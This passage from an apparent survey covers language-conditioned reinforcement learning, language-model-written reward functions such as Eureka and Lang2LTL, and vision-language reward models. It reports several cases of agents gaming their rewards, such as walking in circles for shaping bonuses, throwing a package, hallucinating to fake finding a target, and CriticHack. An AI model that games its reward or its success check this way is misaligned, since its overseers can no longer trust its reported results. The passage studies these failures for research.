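The first two tasks require no language, because the target is always the red ball. Comparing the second and third rows therefore gives a rough idea of how much more data the agent needs when language matters. It needed about three times as much when the target varied and it had to read the instruction. But it needed at least 50,000 demonstrations even when it could ignore the words.

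Some of that threefold increase came from how the network processed images. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) removed a step that shrank the image and discarded detail before the network combined it with the instruction. Learning to reach a named object then took 381,000 episodes, down from about 1.3 million. Learning to reach the red ball among varied objects took 200,000, down from 273,000. The task with language now needed about twice as many episodes as the one without, instead of almost five times as many.

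Better teaching also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. When the program demonstrated only puzzles that the agent had failed, the easiest task took fewer than 2,000 demonstrations, and the next two took about half to two thirds as many as before. Training first on reaching named objects in one room roughly halved the number needed for nine rooms, but training first on a maze with only one object increased that number to between 444,000 and 602,000.

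Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that agents would have to learn from at least a thousand times fewer demonstrations before a real person could teach them. For reaching a named object in one room, that would mean fewer than 200 demonstrations, which one patient person could provide.

### Exploration or misunderstanding?

An agent that learns from demonstrations does not have to find the goal by chance. In BabyAI, reinforcement learning needed roughly 2 to 10 times as many episodes as imitation learning needed demonstrations. Exploration probably accounts for only part of this difference, because a demonstration also shows the right action at every step. Poor exploration cannot explain every failure, since an agent trained on a million demonstrations succeeded only 77% of the time on the hardest level. Changes to the network raised this to 90.4%.

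In Fu and colleagues' tests in new houses, replacing the exact planner with trial and error lowered performance by 56.5 percentage points, even with a reward model trained on the true rewards. Keeping the planner but using a reward inferred from demonstrations lowered it by 29.3 points. Exploration was therefore the larger problem in these tests, though the planner also had the advantage of a complete floor plan.

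Weak exploration could also harm the reward model. When Fu and colleagues trained AGILE by trial and error, it completed none of the tasks that involved moving objects, even in training. A similar adversarial method that used the exact planner instead completed 59.4% of them.

Even with an exact planner and training on the true rewards, the robot failed on 14% of its training tasks and 34% of tasks in new houses. The planner always found the best route for the reward it received, so the failures must have come from the reward model's mistakes about objects, places or commands, not from poor exploration.

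Consistent mistakes can also do more harm than random ones. When Goyal and colleagues added substantial random noise to LEARN's scores in one Atari task, the agent still learned faster than it did without language. But LEARN's errors in interpreting "jump" consistently favoured the wrong movements and slowed learning.

### Uneven comparisons

Several main results compare an agent that had instructions with agents that had none. Kaplan and colleagues took the competing agents' scores in Montezuma's Revenge from another paper and from a leaderboard that did not list training times. They reported single scores with no measure of variation between runs.

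Results can vary widely between runs of the same method. In one of Hui and colleagues' tests, agents needed 611,000 episodes on average to learn to reach a named object, with a standard deviation of 760,000 over ten runs. With only three runs, the standard error of that average would be about 440,000, so a twofold difference between two methods could easily be due to chance. LC-RL's results are averages of three runs, and ACTRCE's are averages of two.

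A baseline can also fail because of one poor setting. Hui and colleagues could not at first train an agent on ordinary images to put one object next to another. After they halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the agent learned the task in about 1.3 million episodes. A researcher who tunes a new method but not the baseline may therefore measure the effect of the tuning.

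Most systems were also tested in only one game or simulated world. LEARN's agents beat a baseline that used the same learner, with ten runs per condition. That is stronger evidence than a leaderboard score, but all the tasks came from Montezuma's Revenge. Experiments in a second game could have shown whether counting button presses works elsewhere.

### What a survey expected in 2019

Luketina and colleagues thought the field had focused too much on instructions written for a particular task. Few studies used descriptive text such as manuals and wikis, and fewer drew on general knowledge from large collections of text. They also called for standard tests, so that researchers could compare methods properly.

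The survey predicted that pretrained language networks would first help agents understand reworded instructions. An agent trained on "fetch a stick" might then understand "return with a stick". Hill and colleagues confirmed much of this a year later. The survey also warned that pretraining alone would not connect words with objects or actions that the agent had never encountered.

Luketina and colleagues imagined that an agent could eventually ask a language model to complete "to open the door, I need to..." and get the answer "turn the handle". They hoped such knowledge would let agents learn faster than they would from scratch. They also thought a fairly small set of instructions might be enough to connect that knowledge to a particular environment.

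According to the survey, existing tasks were unlikely to show much benefit from real text. BabyAI has six colours and four kinds of object, and its agents see each word thousands of times. In ordinary language, most words are rare, so knowledge from other text is more useful. The survey therefore recommended more realistic environments, such as simulated houses and Minecraft, where people would have more to describe.

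### What more text could fix

More text can help an agent with synonyms and common knowledge about the world. One BabyAI level requires the agent to unlock doors that the instruction doesn't mention. It was the only level where the success rate fell with the improved network. The rate went from 87.2% to 84.0%, but this may be chance because each version was run only once. Ordinary text contains the missing fact that a locked door needs a key. It can also suggest a sensible order of steps, which would shorten the search for a solution.

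But the agent would still have to find the key, recognise it in an image and pick it up. These abilities depend on experience with the environment, or on images and recordings from similar environments. A robot also cannot learn from text written in advance whether the cup is on the tray now, so it needs a camera or another sensor, and some way to judge what the sensor detects.

A command may not include all the information the agent needs. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026), a benchmark that describes the same tasks in varying amounts of detail, gives the example "clean the shoes". The agent has to work out which shoes to clean and how. It can use general knowledge to choose a brush and some water, but if there are three pairs by the door, it may have to look for the dirty ones or ask.

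## What changed when language models began to write reward functions?

The systems of the 2010s needed a dictionary, a grammar or a set of paired examples before they could turn a command into a formal reward. In 2023, several research groups used GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, for much of this work. The rest of the system changed less, since the robot still needed named variables that described its surroundings and a planner or learning algorithm to find the right actions.

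### Choosing the numbers in a reward

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote a fixed list of simple reward terms for each type of robot. GPT-4 only chose targets and weights for them. The reward has the form

R = −Σ wᵢ × nᵢ(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the gap between the robot's state and the target for term i, nᵢ measures the size of that gap, and wᵢ is the weight. Suppose that for "sit down", GPT-4 sets a target height of 0.15 metres with a weight of 10 and a target tilt of 0 with a weight of 1. A robot standing level at 0.35 metres gets a reward of −10 × 0.2 = −2. If it sits down to the target height but tilts by 0.3 radians, it gets −0.3. It gets the maximum reward, 0, when it meets both targets.

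GPT-4 first described the motion in English by filling in a template, then wrote code that set the numbers in the reward function. Without the description, its reward for opening a drawer often left out moving the hand to the handle. Its general knowledge helped with indirect commands such as "It's early in the morning, make the robot head towards the sun", which requires knowing that the sun rises in the east.

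A motion optimiser then used a physics simulation to plan a short series of movements with the highest reward, and replanned continually as the robot moved. The system reliably completed 90% of 17 tasks involving a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm and hand. A system in which the language model called ready-made skills, such as walking or closing the hand, completed 50%.

GPT-4 replaced the 2015 system's alignment model and the demonstrations used to train it. The fixed terms, which had blanks for numbers, replaced MacGlashan's reward templates, and the optimiser replaced the planner. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed terms limit what a user can ask for. For example, their rewards could not change over time, and each new type of robot needed its own template.

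### Writing the whole reward

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed list of terms. An expert describes the environment as a set of Python classes, such as one for a robot that includes its gripper position, and GPT-4 writes a program that calculates the reward at every step. If the program crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again. These retries reduced the error rate from 10% to almost zero.

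Language models replaced the dictionary and grammar of a parser like Williams's. The programs they wrote could reward intermediate steps as well as the final goal. These systems still used named variables and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, robots trained with the generated rewards did about as well as robots trained with expert-written ones, or better. One generated reward for opening a door led to faster learning than the expert's because it left out the last stage, holding the door steady. A reward can therefore look better in a comparison partly because it covers less of the task.

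After training, a user could watch a video of the robot and suggest changes. When the researchers told a simulated four-legged robot to "lie down", its body ended up facing the wrong way. Given one sentence of feedback about the correct direction, GPT-4 wrote a reward that fixed this.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the revision as well. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables, along with a description of the task.
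2. It writes 16 reward functions.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy with each one.
4. A separate measure of success, written by people, scores the policies.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Five rounds of 16 produced 80 reward functions, and the researchers repeated the search five times for each task. Writing 16 at once also guards against faulty code. If each program had an independent 50% chance of failing to run, the chance that all 16 failed would be 0.5¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000.

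According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or exceeded them on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure appears to include ties. Without the record of the reward's separate parts, Eureka's average score on the first set fell by 28.6%.

Eureka replaced the human programmer's trial and error but kept the learner, the state variables and the human-written measure of success. It also needed a lot of simulated practice. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes an alternative that needs less practice, in which a model revises a robot's program after a single trial. However, this method's best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

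### Temporal logic without local training data

A general model also made it easier to translate commands about order. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* describes Lang2LTL, which handles "go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank" in three steps:

1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
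2. A language model converts each phrase and each entry in a database of landmarks into a list of numbers, and the system chooses the closest match.
3. Another language model translates the simplified command "go to A, but only after visiting B" into ♦A ∧ (¬A U B), and the software puts the landmarks back in.

The third step still needed training. The researchers collected 1,156 commands paired with formulas and expanded them to almost 50,000 by swapping the placeholders. But the model never had to learn the names of local places, so the system could work in a new city without retraining. The language models replaced the recurrent translator used by Oh and colleagues. The system kept their planner and used the landmark database to test whether the robot had reached a place.

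In 21 unfamiliar cities, Lang2LTL translated 81.8% of commands correctly. Each of the first two steps was about 98% accurate, so most errors probably came from the third. On the Cleanup World commands of 2018, it reached 78% without training on them. The original network, which had trained on commands from that dataset, reached 96%. Lang2LTL still had difficulty with formulas of an unfamiliar type.

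A real four-legged robot used Lang2LTL to interpret 52 commands in two buildings. The planner recognised that 12 of them were impossible to carry out. A system that directly wrote Python code produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52. This comparison may favour Lang2LTL, because the 52 appear to include only commands that it translated correctly.

Other researchers reduced the need for labelled data further. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) used at most 12 human-labelled examples and performed about as well as translators trained on thousands. By 2025, researchers had turned to checking the translations, as in *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) and the benchmark *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025).

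### How often does the code work?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested generated shaping rewards in MiniGrid, the same family of grid puzzles as BabyAI. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote a reward function in one attempt or revised it up to three times after short training runs. These are the average success rates over ten runs:

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revision | Human-written |
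|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Use a key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Find the goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Generated rewards helped most when the task had clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key. The last two tasks had fewer such steps to reward, and agents did best on them without shaping.

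One failed reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. With the training discount factor of 0.99, an agent that keeps walking can collect almost 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. This function has the same flaw as the bonus for reaching cell B in the corridor, and potential-based shaping would have prevented it. Wang and colleagues did not require the generated rewards to be potential-based.

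For the first task in the table, they also trained agents on five generated rewards, using five random seeds for each. The choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, and the seed accounted for almost none.

Some of the failures came from poor documentation. In the main experiment, Haiku sometimes confused the numbers that stand for the game's actions, but these errors disappeared from the rewards used in training when the prompt described the interface fully. With that prompt, the larger Claude Opus 5 reached 91% on the first task and 84% on the second in one attempt. Revision raised both to 99.9%, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

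Robot simulations provide stronger evidence of variation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that compares six published methods with the same amount of training. In one round of Eureka, all eight rewards a model wrote for pressing a button passed the checks for coding errors. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst produced one that never succeeded. The researchers also tested 30 refinements from this literature and their own work, but only four clearly helped.

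Results on real robots depend on more than the reward. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot trained in simulation with a Eureka reward did not move forward in the real world. DrEureka, a later version, prompts the language model to write a reward that encourages safe behaviour and to choose how much to vary the simulated physics. With the new reward alone, the robot walked at 1.21 metres per second. Adding the varied physics raised its speed to 1.83, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed version.

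### The goal and the way of reaching it

Older work on shaping kept the goal separate from the rewards that help an agent reach it. Eureka does this too, because it looks for the reward R whose trained policy scores highest on a separate measure F:

best R = argmax F(policy trained with R)

Measuring success separately from reward makes bad rewards detectable. Wang's circling agent collected plenty of reward, but its success rate showed that something was wrong. The same check failed on simulated running tasks because they have no definition of success. The software recorded a success rate of 0 and warned of cheating in every round, so Haiku kept removing useful parts of the reward.

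A separate measure of the goal is not enough if the instruction also specifies how to reach it. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a simulated humanoid robot to stand behind a package and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package there, which counted as a success. Williams's robot had similarly pushed a block aside instead of driving around it.

RDA (Reward Design Agent) uses GPT-5 to revise the reward for each part of the instruction based on videos of the trained robot. In one round, the robot pushed the package with its torso. GPT-5 then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand scores 0, the robot gets no reward for moving the package.

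On four humanoid tasks, policies trained with RDA scored 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's, but succeeded slightly less often than Eureka's. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, gave these scores based on videos, so it may have missed some of the same problems as GPT-5. In BIRD's tests, RDA was less consistent on humanoid and care tasks, where it is hard to see whether the robot has succeeded.

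The measure of success can also be wrong. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl in BIRD, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's human-written reward. Two of the researchers watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. They then wrote simple programs that earned a similar reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Two raters are very few, but a robot that hops backwards is clearly unnatural. Keeping the goal separate is still good practice, as long as someone also tests it.

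### What reading the code can reveal

Generated code is easier to inspect than a neural network like AGILE's. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an example of a reward that Claude wrote for a humanoid robot learning to walk. Leaving out the penalties, it is

3.5 × tanh(speed) × upright × heading + upright + 0.8 × heading + 0.5 × height

Suppose that posture, heading and height are each scored from 0 to 1. A robot that stands still perfectly gets 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 per step. If it tries to walk and reaches a speed of 0.5, but its posture score drops to 0.5 and its heading score to 0.8, it gets about 2.29. Its first clumsy steps therefore earn slightly less than standing still, even before penalties for hopping and falling. The researchers contrast this reward with a successful design that rewards forward speed separately.

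Such a fault is easier to find after training has failed. A designer cannot predict exactly what a learning algorithm will do with a reward just by reading it, so Eureka trains a policy with each candidate reward.

Watching the robot has limits too. In BIRD, a simulated robot that scratched a patient's arm scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see in a video, but someone reading the code could at least check whether it contains a limit on force. The raters' judgements of success correlated strongly with the benchmark's scores on tabletop tasks (0.78), but only weakly on care tasks (0.36) and humanoid tasks (0.26).

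### When the variables run out

The older parsers failed when a command required a predicate that no programmer had written. Language models are less limited because they can build new tests from existing variables, as GPT-5 did for the contact of both hands. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at choosing the relevant variables but less good at combining them into a reward. When they started Eureka from a human-written reward, it did better than both that reward and Eureka without it.

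*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that reward code requires a symbolic representation of the environment. A simulator provides the necessary variables, but for their experiments on a real robot arm, Xie and colleagues had to estimate objects' positions with a depth camera and an image-segmentation model. Lang2LTL similarly depends on its landmark database, and picks at random if a city has two Starbucks branches with the same description.

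Adding more variables to the interface does not always help. When Wang and colleagues removed a text description of recent events, average success on the corridor task rose from 55% to 87%. The results varied widely over only five runs, but the generated code suggests that the descriptions had led Haiku to write overly specific rules.

The choice of variables also limits how much a model's general knowledge can help. GPT-4 may use the fact that a wine glass is fragile to add a penalty for squeezing it, if the simulator reports grip force. If the simulator reports only positions, GPT-4 cannot write a reward function that measures that force directly.

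## What changed when pretrained models began to judge behaviour and suggest goals?

Generated reward code can use only the variables that someone has provided. A model that takes images as input can score what the camera shows, and one that takes text can score a written description of it. Kaplan's detector for Montezuma's Revenge had already scored how well images matched sentences, but it learned from 15,000 frames of a single game. From 2022, researchers used much larger pretrained models to score behaviour, and some also used language models to suggest what an agent should try next.

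### Comparing an image with a sentence

CLIP turns a matching photograph and caption into similar lists of numbers, or embeddings. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity directly as a reward:

R(s) = (L · I) / (|L| × |I|)

Here L is the embedding of the sentence, I is the embedding of an image of state s, and the bars stand for the length of an embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If L is (3, 4) and I is (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the reward is 24 / 25 = 0.96. An image with the embedding (5, 0) would give a reward of 15 / 25 = 0.6.

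The researchers trained a simulated humanoid with sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and no other reward. It succeeded 100% of the time at five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. One of the researchers judged the attempts, counting each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time.

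The results depended on the size of the model and on the graphics. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models, and its success rate with the other three was 0%. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate was only 36% even with the largest model. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100%. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents.

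A second sentence can help to remove irrelevant detail. Rocamonde and colleagues described the ordinary scene as "a humanoid robot" and gave more weight to the direction from that description's embedding to the goal's. This brought the rewards closer to human judgements of kneeling, especially with the smaller models.

### Learning from people who play on video

Minecraft's blocky animals don't look much like the photographs CLIP learned from. *MineDojo* (2022) therefore introduced MineCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 640,000 pairs of short YouTube clips and the words players spoke over them. MineCLIP compares a sentence with the last 16 frames of the game.

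To turn this comparison into a reward, the researchers also gave MineCLIP some wrong descriptions. If the task is "shear a sheep", these might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". MineCLIP estimates the probability P that the clip matches the right description rather than one of the others, and with N descriptions in all, the reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

With four descriptions, guessing would give a probability of 0.25. A clip with P = 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, and a clip with P = 0.2 gets no reward because it falls below 0.25.

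Averaged over eight tasks with animals and monsters, agents trained with MineCLIP's reward succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 45% for agents trained with hand-written rewards and 7% for agents rewarded only for success. The difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards was not statistically significant, but eight tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good. Agents trained with ordinary CLIP never succeeded, so fine-tuning on video from the game was essential here.

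The threshold mattered just as much. On the four animal tasks, agents averaged 42% with it and 2% when they received the raw probability P as their reward. The researchers also tried rewarding agents for the change in P from one step to the next, which resembles potential-based shaping without discounting. They wanted to stop agents from standing still and staring at an object to collect its reward. They report that this worked better for static objects such as a portal, but agents trained this way averaged only 2% on the animal tasks, possibly because a cow can wander out of view and lower P whatever the agent does.

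Four other tasks, such as digging a hole, had no programmed test of success, so MineCLIP both supplied the reward and judged the result. Its judgments matched people's almost perfectly on 200 attempts per task that those people had selected. This match is weaker evidence that MineCLIP can reliably judge an agent trained to raise the same score.

### Judging behaviour in words

A language model can also judge behaviour if a program first describes it in text. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of a game, the user's wishes and the outcome of an episode, then asked whether the outcome met those wishes. They used the answer as the reward, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

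Having a pretrained model judge behaviour from a few examples suits goals that are easier to illustrate than to define. In one game, an agent bargained over books, hats and balls, and the user conveyed the desired style, such as "stubborn", through three example negotiations with short explanations. GPT-3's rewards were correct 90% of the time. Agents trained on those rewards negotiated in the right style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained with the true reward. A small model trained only on the same three examples gave correct rewards half of the time and needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3.

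In a simpler game, where a player accepts or rejects a share of some money, removing the explanation from a single example cut the accuracy of GPT-3's rewards by about 32 percentage points. Ten people tried the negotiation system with styles they chose. They rated agents trained for their style 3.7 out of 5 and agents trained for the opposite style 1.6.

In a third set of games, GPT-3 labelled only 61% of cases correctly, but 88% of the agents' choices were right. An agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome, whereas a label counted as correct only if GPT-3 named no wrong outcomes. A reward model's accuracy can therefore understate its usefulness as well as overstate it.

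Asking a large model about every episode is expensive. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, asked their questions in advance and trained a small network on the answers. Their agent played NetHack. The language model Llama 2 read pairs of the game's messages, such as "The door opens.", and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. The small network learned a reward r for each message so that

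P(message 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

For example, if two messages have rewards of 2 and 1, Llama 2 should prefer the first 73% of the time. During play, the agent receives no reward for a message whose reward is below a threshold. Otherwise, the software divides the reward by a power of the number of times the message has already appeared in the episode, so the agent gains little from triggering the same message repeatedly.

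Agents trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They killed more monsters and survived for longer, whereas the others hurried down into more dangerous levels. But the method relied on messages from agents that had already trained for up to a billion steps to maximise the score.

Two reasonable rewards can produce unintended behaviour when combined. In one task, agents had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the reward for success completed the task about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They killed a yellow mould, ate it and began to hallucinate, then waited near a monster until it looked like the oracle, which the game's test accepted. Agents trained on the reward for success alone never found this trick. With a slightly reworded prompt for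 Llama 2, agents learned to go down and look for the real oracle.

### Asking a model what to try

The agents of 2020 that invented their own goals swapped words to do so, which produced nonsense such as "grow red lamp". Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, asked a language model for goals instead. Their method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), works as follows:

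1. A program describes what the agent can see and which actions it has.
2. The language model suggests goals, and the software removes any that the agent has already achieved in that episode.
3. After each action, a program describes what happened.
4. If the description is similar enough to one of the suggestions, the agent earns their cosine similarity as a reward.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, about 65% of the suggestions were sensible and possible. Agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, while agents that only sought novelty unlocked fewer than three. A version with a perfect list of goals and exact rewards reached nine. Some of that gap came from goals missing from the model's suggestions, such as making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent therefore got no reward for learning. Removing suggested goals once the agent had achieved them was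 essential to the method.

*Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) used the manuals that Atari's game developers had released. A language model extracted and summarised the relevant passages, and a reasoning step determined which game events earned an extra reward. Branavan's Civilization II agent had to learn what its manual's words meant from the results of its games, whereas these models could already read English. The system still needed a way to detect the events on the screen.

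### Rewards that made learning worse

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested similarity rewards in three harder settings: Montezuma's Revenge, a long MiniGrid task and the original version of Crafter. They fine-tuned image and video versions of CLIP on expert play in each game. One reward model followed PixL2R, and the other was a variant of ELLM with fixed instructions from experts. For comparison, they used DEIR, a bonus for novelty that involves no language. The scores below measure how consistently agents completed the parts of each task:

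| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| PixL2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM variant with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| PixL2R with BiMI, plus novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM variant with BiMI, plus novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

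Without the BiMI remedy, both language rewards did worse than no extra reward. The main cause seems to have been false positives. The models gave high scores to clips played backwards, instructions with a "not" added, and recordings that contained only the first of two steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards across large parts of the room, even for falling off a ledge.

Huang and colleagues explain the harm as an overestimate of a state's value. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a false reward makes the goal seem 5 steps away, so that the state seems to be worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the agent still has to go back and complete the instruction, the goal may be 15 steps away and the state worth only 0.21. They show that such overestimates raise an upper limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, while missed rewards do not, though this does not prove that every false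 positive slows learning.

They also ran a direct test with a perfect reward model. In one version, they removed a percentage of its rewards, and in the other, they added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of places on the map. The added rewards did more damage, but there were also more of them, because a map has far more places than subgoals. Real tasks have the same imbalance.

BiMI (Binary Mutual Information) pays for each instruction only once, and only if the similarity passes a high threshold, which the researchers set using correct examples. It also reduces rewards that occur too often:

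r = max(1 − f, 0) if the similarity passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here f is the share of recent steps on which that instruction passed the threshold. If "climb the ladder" passes on 30% of steps, the reward falls to 0.7. In MiniGrid, the one-off threshold alone raised PixL2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2, and the frequency term raised it to 37.5. In Crafter, the frequency term lowered the score from 10.7 to 8.0.

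BiMI's published improvements are relative to the faulty language rewards. Adding BiMI's language rewards to the novelty bonus worked much better than the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about equally well in MiniGrid and clearly worse in Crafter.

### When a false positive is harmless

These results seem to conflict with AGILE's, where early false positives may have helped the agent to learn. One difference is that AGILE's reward model kept learning from the agent's mistakes, while Huang's models stayed fixed. Some of their errors, such as the reward for falling, also led the agent away from the goal. Huang and colleagues accept that rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help exploration, as long as the reward stays small.

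Errors were also tolerable in Du's experiments. When the researchers replaced ELLM's perfect descriptions with those of a network trained on about 1,700 captions, the network often reported achievements that had not happened. Agents unlocked fewer achievements than before but still did fairly well. The network described only actions that had succeeded, and an agent could earn the reward for each goal only once per episode, so it could gain only a limited amount from any one mistake. ELLM was also meant to encourage a wide range of behaviour, and rewarding the wrong useful action does less harm to that aim than it would in a task with a single goal.

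### How accurate are current reward models?

By 2026, most of this work concerned robots. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including their own RoboReward, on videos of robots. Each model graded the final result from 1 to 5. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 grades on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained on robot data, was off by 0.91. The larger version of RoboReward was the most accurate overall, but it was off by 1.39 on one set of videos of a two-armed robot.

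Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, ran a more demanding test. They labelled 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks and marked every moment when progress was made or lost. They then compared 27 ways of scoring the videos. The table gives a selection, in which GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are general models and the others except the clock are methods designed for robots:

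| Method | Agreement with elapsed time | Ranking of finished attempts | Setbacks noticed | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.89 | 0.60 | 20% | 69% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
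| RoboReward (smaller version) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 0.08 | 50% | 11% |

The first column of numbers is a common measure of quality, based on whether scores rise steadily during successful videos. A score that tracked only elapsed time would be perfect on this measure. The second column compares the final scores with how much of the task each robot completed, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The best models rank attempts well. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of tasks, while a random choice would be right less than half of the time.

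Following progress during an attempt is much harder. About one change in ten was a setback, so a model that reported setbacks at random would be right about 10% of the time. TOPReward is right only slightly more often. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two images at a time instead of seeing the whole sequence, it detected 36% of setbacks, up from 24%, but only a third of the setbacks it reported were real.

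Models detected dropped objects more easily than objects put in the wrong place. A cup placed neatly on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Models designed for robots detected such errors more often than general models did, but none detected more than half of them. None of the 27 models could indicate that the camera had missed the decisive moment. Extra cameras helped several models that could take each view as a separate input.

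Fine-tuning on robot data thus matters less than fine-tuning on Minecraft videos did for CLIP. The best general models now rank attempts better than the specialised ones, and researchers are looking for better ways to get judgements from them. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability that the model assigns to the task being complete, rather than asking it for a number. In Liang's test, using a fairly small model, it chose the most complete attempt less often than chance. *D&A* (2026) has a model describe the scene before assessing progress, because models that do both at once tend to credit failed attempts with progress. The paper reports results at least as good as those of specially trained reward models.

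### Choosing an attempt or training on the score

Liang and colleagues argue that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on its use. To filter recordings for training data, it only has to rank whole attempts roughly correctly. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Robometer or RoboReward ranked the attempts, the top tenth contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth. This was true even of RoboReward, which missed almost every setback.

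Reinforcement learning is more demanding because the robot looks for whatever raises the score. Some systems use estimated progress as a potential. In one of Liang's videos, a robot knocked over the shelf while putting books away, and two of nine models gave a higher score at the end than before the accident. If either model supplied the potential, the robot would lose no reward for the accident.

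If the robot also receives a correct reward for success, then by the shaping theorem these mistakes don't change which policy is best, although learning may be slow. Many of these systems have no such reward, so a mistake about the final scene becomes part of the goal. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training against a fixed reward model could make a robot both complete its task more often and handle the wrong object more often.
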